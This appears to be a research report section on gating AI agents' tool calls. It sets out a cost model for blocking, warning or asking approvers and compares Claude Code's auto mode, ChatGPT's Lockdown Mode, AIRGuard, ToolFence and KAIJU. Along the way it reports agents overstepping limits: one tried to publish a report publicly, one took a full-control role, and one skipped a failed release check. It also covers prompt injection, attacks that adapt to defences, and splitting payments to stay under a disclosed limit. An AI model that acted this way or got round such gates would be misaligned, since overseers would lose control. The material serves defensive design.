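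*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that can do more than block or warn. It can also log a call, inspect a script before it runs, or run the script in a sandbox. A sandbox lets the system observe what a script does without risking the user's real files, but it doesn't help with a bank transfer, which has no effect until it reaches the bank.

### A simple cost rule

Suppose a signal has flagged a call. Let *p* be the chance that the call is harmful, *H* the harm it would do, and *D* the cost of stopping a legitimate call. Let *w* be the share of harmful calls that a warning prevents, and *c* the cost of giving the warning. Then the average cost per flagged call is:

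cost of blocking = (1 − *p*)*D*

cost of warning = *p*(1 − *w*)*H* + *c*

In the earlier classifier example, *p* was 0.17, or about one flagged call in six. With that value, and with *D* at 50 euros, *w* at 0.5 and *c* at 1 euro, blocking costs 0.83 × 50 = 41.50 euros. Warning costs 851 euros if the harm is 10,000 euros, but only 9.50 euros if the harm is 100 euros. Blocking and warning cost the same when the harm is about 476 euros. These inputs are illustrative, and operators would have to use their own.

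Solving for *p* gives the chance of harm above which blocking is cheaper:

*p* = (*D* − *c*) / [(1 − *w*)*H* + *D*]

This is about 1% for a harm of 10,000 euros and 49% for a harm of 100 euros. The same signal can therefore be good enough to block bank transfers but too weak to block changes to a calendar.

A warning is better than doing nothing if *pwH* is greater than *c*, which here means any harm above about 12 euros. This threshold is low, but it rises as *w* falls, and *w* probably falls as the number of warnings grows. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) cites research in which people did not reliably heed security warnings.

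Asking an approver adds two more quantities. Let *m* be the share of harmful calls the approver lets through, and *a* the cost of the delay and the approver's time. If the approver releases every legitimate call, then:

cost of asking = *pmH* + *a*

The table gives all amounts in euros and uses *a* = 5. It compares a careful approver, who misses 10% of harmful calls, with one who misses 83%, the rate for Anthropic's testers early in a session.

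| Harm | Warn | Ask a careful approver | Ask a careless approver | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 22 | 146 | 41.5 |
| 10,000 | 851 | 175 | 1,416 | 41.5 |

With the careful approver, asking is cheapest for harms between about 59 and 2,150 euros. Above that, the few harmful calls the approver misses cost more than blocking every flagged call. With the careless approver, asking is never cheapest. The result also depends on *D*. If stopping a legitimate payment cost 500 euros, perhaps because a supplier would halt a delivery, blocking would cost 415 euros per flagged call, and asking the careful approver would be cheapest even for a harm of 10,000 euros.

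The rule works with averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 euros like a guaranteed loss of 100 euros. A company that could not survive the larger loss should set a lower threshold for blocking than the rule gives. Operators may also be unable to put a price on some harms, such as a leak of medical records. Bhatia and Neuman propose setting the threshold mainly by reversibility, because it determines whether a wrong decision can be remedied. This rule is cruder, but the operator only needs to know whether an action can be undone.

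### How Claude Code combines the responses

Anthropic warns the agent about suspicious content and refuses dangerous actions. In auto mode, a separate check scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If a text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the system still passes it on, with a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to the user's request.

When a sub-agent finishes its part of a task for another agent, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did. If something looks wrong, the system attaches a warning to the result instead of discarding it, since a false alarm would otherwise waste all of the sub-agent's work. The agent that receives the result may ignore the warning, but a warning is easier to justify here because the classifier still checks any dangerous call that agent makes afterwards and can block it.

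The system refuses dangerous calls, gives the agent the reason, and tells it to look for a safer way to do the task and not to work around the refusal. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore leads to a single retry. If a retry cost 2 euros, blocking would be cheaper than warning for any harm above about 8 euros. But a retry only helps if another route exists. In the tests by Ahad and colleagues, agents never recovered from a false alarm.

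In August 2026, Anthropic described three dangerous actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing website. The system refused and asked the user what to do. In another, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a role with full control of the account. In all three cases, the agent found a safer path or consulted the user. Anthropic selected these examples, so they show that recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

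Claude Code hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the run if it is unattended. This stops an agent that keeps attempting a harmful action, but it can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent making only harmless calls would reach 20 refusals after 5,000 calls on average, which could end a long overnight run.

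The classifier has no discretion to allow some actions. Anthropic says it should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The operator can also write rules that always require a person's approval, and according to Anthropic's documentation, these still apply in auto mode. If the server that reviews an action returns no verdict, the software refuses the action.

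One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure does not support the claim about legitimate tasks, because it counts correct refusals and false alarms together.

### Switching a function off or labelling it

OpenAI gives ChatGPT users both a block, Lockdown Mode, and a warning, the Elevated Risk label, against prompt injections that could send private data to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), Lockdown Mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network, and switches off other functions, including Agent Mode and file downloads. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending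 it to personal accounts in June.

A user or administrator turns on Lockdown Mode in advance, and no signal is needed to trigger it. The functions it blocks stay off whether or not a particular use would be dangerous. This prevents missed detections for those functions but also blocks every legitimate use of them. OpenAI says most users don't need it and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams. In terms of the cost rule, these users have a high *H* and are willing to accept a high *D*. Administrators of company accounts can narrow the block by choosing which apps, and which actions within them, remain available.

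Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* explains that the mode blocks only the last stage of an injection attack, in which the data leaves, and that hidden instructions can still influence the model's answers. A user could therefore still receive a false summary of a document.

The warning is an "Elevated Risk" label, which OpenAI places on functions whose dangers its safeguards do not yet fully address. In Codex, the company's coding agent, the label appears beside the internet access setting, with an explanation of the risks and of when access is appropriate, and the user then decides. Lockdown Mode does not affect this setting, so users who have turned that mode on can still give Codex internet access. The settings screen also lets them limit access to particular websites.

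Users who see a label have to judge a risk before they know which action will cause it. Matt Robb had the same problem when he chose "Always" for Meta's Muse. The company gives no figures on how many people change their minds after seeing a label, so *w* is unknown for these labels.

### When a correct refusal still costs the user

The cost rule so far counts only the legitimate calls that a gate stops. Bhatia and Neuman argue that correct refusals can also harm the user, and that designers of authorisation systems have mostly ignored this. In their example, a user asks an agent to rent a flat. The agent pays a holding deposit, which the user will lose if the application is not completed. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, far more than the user agreed to share. A security monitor detects this and ends the process. This protects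 the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and gets only an error message as an explanation.

A person could have negotiated with the agency or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy, but the monitor removed that choice.

To include this loss in the cost rule, let *S* be what the user loses when a harmful call is stopped partway through a task. Blocking incurs this loss for every harmful call, and warning incurs it whenever the warning works. The harm at which blocking and warning cost the same then rises by exactly *S*. With a deposit of 300 euros, this threshold would rise from about 476 to 776 euros, because stopping a harmful call saves the user only the harm minus the lost deposit.

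Bhatia and Neuman also question whether a gate can determine that an action is wrong. A system can verify that a payment stays under a limit, both before and after it happens, but not that the user wanted it, because nobody can observe the user's intention directly. Later feedback is a poor substitute, since people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. They conclude that systems should report a definite yes or no on whether the action follows the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of whether it matches the user's intention.

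This distinction is useful, but most gates don't need the strong claim that intention can never be confirmed. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the company clearly did not want this. Intention is hardest to confirm when the request is vague, such as "clean up old branches". A single-use grant avoids part of this problem because the gate compares the action with something the approver has explicitly agreed to, but deciding which actions need a grant still involves an estimate.

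For actions that can be undone, Bhatia and Neuman want each permission to include its own remedy, such as releasing reserved money or cancelling a pending charge, so that the remedy is still available after one company's agent passes the task to another's. For losses that cannot be undone, they want the system to consult the user before it stops. The user would see a short summary of what is complete or pending, what the system has reversed and what it cannot reverse.

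They warn that if their proposal makes mistakes easy to undo, developers may let agents guess more often, much as some researchers think drivers take more risks in safer cars. They therefore want every reversal to count against the agent that caused it. They have not tested any of this, and they call the effect on developers a hypothesis.

### How much work gates prevent

Experiments with two systems give some idea of how much legitimate work a gate blocks. Qin and colleagues built AIRGuard, which checks whether the user's task or the operator's policy justifies each action. They tested it on DTAP-150, which has 50 harmless and 100 malicious tasks in areas such as finance, law and file management.

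| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% / 6% | 94% / 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% / 1% | 90% / 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% / 4% | 86% / 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% / 3% | 90% / 78% |

Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 100 contained an attack, the gate would cause about 300 harmless tasks to fail for each attack it stopped with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already resisted most attacks. With GPT-5.3-codex, it would be about 50. The gate would be worth having only if a successful attack did at least that many times as much damage as a failed task.

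Qin and colleagues also tried putting the same policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing it. No harmless work was lost, but 17% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 22% without the policy and 4% with enforcement. The drop from 22% to 17% is small enough to be chance. This is some of the nearest evidence on *w*, although a policy in the prompt differs from a warning about a particular call. Preventing 5 of 22 successful attacks gives a *w* of about 0.23, less than half the value in the cost example. With that figure, blocking becomes cheaper than warning at a harm of about 310 euros instead of 476.

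*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports much smaller losses. Across four benchmarks, the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points with Qwen3-max and by 1.0 to 2.3 points with Llama 3.3 70B. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls, including where each sensitive argument may come from. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list. If a call is not on the list, a separate model can review it and add a permission for that task.

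The review step let the agent complete more tasks with almost no loss of security. In a test with Llama under attack, the agent completed 40.1% of tasks without any defence and 44.3% with ToolFence, because refusing the attacker's calls let it return to the user's task. When the researchers removed the review, so that the system refused every call missing from the original list, completion fell to 35.8%, while the rate of successful attacks fell only from 5.1% to 4.8%.

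The ToolFence and AIRGuard teams used different tasks and models, so their results don't show that ToolFence is several times less disruptive. Both teams also tested an older defence called MELON. It reduced completion of harmless tasks by 34 to 52 points in the AIRGuard experiments on DTAP-150, but by only about 5 points in the ToolFence experiments on AgentDojo. The choice of tasks and models can matter more than the choice of gate, so operators need to measure the loss on their own work.

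### Should the agent learn why its call was refused?

After refusing a call, the gate has to return an answer to the agent. Claude Code gives a reason, and ToolFence returns its decision so that the agent can continue with the original task. An honest agent that learns "this address is outside the company" can look for an internal one. Without an explanation, it may treat the refusal as a technical fault. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check.

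In *KAIJU*, Guerin and Guerin (2026) argue that the gate should not tell the model why it refused a call. In their system, a model plans the tool calls, and separate software checks and runs them. If the gate refuses a call, the model receives the same general error message it would get from a broken tool. Because the model cannot tell a refusal from a broken tool, they argue, it cannot learn the gate's rules by trial and error. They cite Nasr and colleagues, who got past 12 defences by adapting their attacks to how each one behaved, with success rates above 90% against most.

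That work is good evidence that determined attackers exploit what they can observe, but it does not show that an agent becomes more dangerous when it reads the reason for a refusal. KAIJU's experiments do not answer that question either, because they measured speed and completed queries, not resistance to attacks.

Withholding the reason also has a drawback. When a call fails in KAIJU, a planning model tries other arguments or another tool. If it cannot recognise a refusal, it will look for another way to achieve the same effect, which Anthropic tells its agent not to do. The gate checks each new attempt, but these checks protect the user only if the rules cover every route. The model can still detect which calls fail, so in principle it could infer a simple rule after enough attempts.

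As a middle option, an operator can tell the agent what kind of rule applies and what it may do next, but not the exact limit. The message "Payments to new accounts need approval" helps an honest agent and gives a hijacked one little to exploit, whereas a hijacked agent told "Payments above 1,000 euros need approval" could send five payments of 960 euros. The operator can record the full reason in a log that the agent cannot read. Neither KAIJU's experiments nor Anthropic's published figures compare agents that receive full, partial and no explanations, so the best amount of detail is a matter of judgement.

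The user should be told why an action was blocked, regardless of what the agent is told. In one AIRGuard test, the agent told the user that the guard had blocked it from running commands and reading the working folder, so the user could tell that a rule had stopped the task. An agent that knows only that a tool failed would report a technical problem, and the user might waste time trying to fix it.

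### When nobody is there to answer

An agent that works overnight may need approval while everyone who could give it is asleep. The simplest solution is for the gate to refuse the action. Anthropic says that recent versions of Claude Code refuse any call that needs approval during an unattended run with no permission mode set, unless the operator has written a rule or program that approves it. KAIJU also refuses a call if the outside service that gives clearance does not respond. Refusing is safe for most actions, but the work may be unfinished in the morning.

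The system can also save the call and wait. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a service that can hold a request for months without keeping the agent running. In one example, an expense claim waits for up to seven days, after which the program passes it to a manager or rejects it. In another, the program sends a reminder after four hours and involves a manager after 24. If the last deadline passes without a decision, the gate should refuse the request, even if a manager has been involved.

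Long waits require separate time limits for the request and the grant. The request to pay the supplier's invoice could wait for a week, but the grant should expire minutes after somebody approves the request. The longer the wait, the more important it is to check the facts again before paying the invoice, because somebody in accounts may have paid it by hand in the meantime.

The agent can also do everything except the final step. It can save an email as a draft, or fill in a payment order and leave it unsigned. The work isn't lost, and the approver can judge the finished result instead of a description. AIRGuard can hold file changes in a separate copy, much like the filesystem by Zhong and colleagues.

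Some actions can also run after a delay. The gate could schedule the payment for noon the next day and notify the accounts department, which could cancel it before then. This is still a warning, because the payment goes ahead if nobody responds, but people have more time to act. If the delay raised *w* from 0.5 to 0.9, warning would be cheaper than blocking for harms of up to about 2,400 euros instead of 476. Moving files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them has a similar effect. Neither method suits an action that an attacker could time for a public holiday, and a delay protects a confidential email only until it is sent.

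A person who returns to a long unattended run may struggle to understand what they are deciding. Bhatia and Neuman list this among the problems they cannot solve, especially when several agents have passed the task along and the original user is offline.

### Trying a signal before it blocks

An operator can test a new signal by letting every call run and recording which ones it would have stopped. After a few weeks, reviewers count how many of the flagged calls were harmless. The operator can then estimate the false alarm rate, the number of requests approvers would receive, and *p*.

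The estimate of *p* will often be rough. If 8 of 48 flagged calls were harmful, the observed share is 17%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. With the other inputs from the cost example, blocking would then become cheaper at a harm of somewhere between about 230 and 990 euros. This uncertainty matters for an action that could do 500 euros' worth of damage, but not for one that could do 10,000 euros' worth.

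The trial can be expensive. If each of those eight harmful calls had done 10,000 euros' worth of damage, letting them run would have cost 80,000 euros, while blocking all 48 calls would have cost 2,000 euros in legitimate work, at 50 euros for each of the 40 harmless calls. For severe harms, the operator should therefore test the signal on records of past calls, or require approval at first and relax the rule later. A trial that lets calls run makes more sense for actions that are easy to reverse.

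An operator who reviews only flagged calls learns nothing about the harmful calls the signal missed. The operator can also review a random sample of unflagged calls, but harmful ones may be too rare to appear in it. Even if people checked 10,000 calls and found none harmful, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. Anthropic's set of real overeager actions was small for a similar reason, since each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session.

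Planting known attacks is a more practical way to find what a classifier misses. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions for Anthropic, which then strengthened its classifier. On a second set of attacks that the developers had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic cautions that the miss rate on artificial attacks does not apply to ordinary use.

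A trial without refusals also cannot show how the agent will behave once the gate starts refusing calls. It might find a safer route, give up, or try to get around the rule. The operator does not learn *D* either, because every legitimate call went through. If the agent sees a warning during the trial, it may change its plans. That helps to estimate *w*, but the recorded calls are then no longer the ones it would have made without the warning. It is therefore better to record silently first and show warnings in a second stage.

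Finally, somebody has to decide which flagged calls were harmful. If the operator counts every call without a complaint as harmless, the trial may measure how much users tolerate or overlook. Bhatia and Neuman raise this problem for any threshold based on user feedback. A reviewer can check a payment by phoning the supplier, but if the request was a vague one to tidy a folder, the reviewer has to ask the user, who may no longer remember what they meant.
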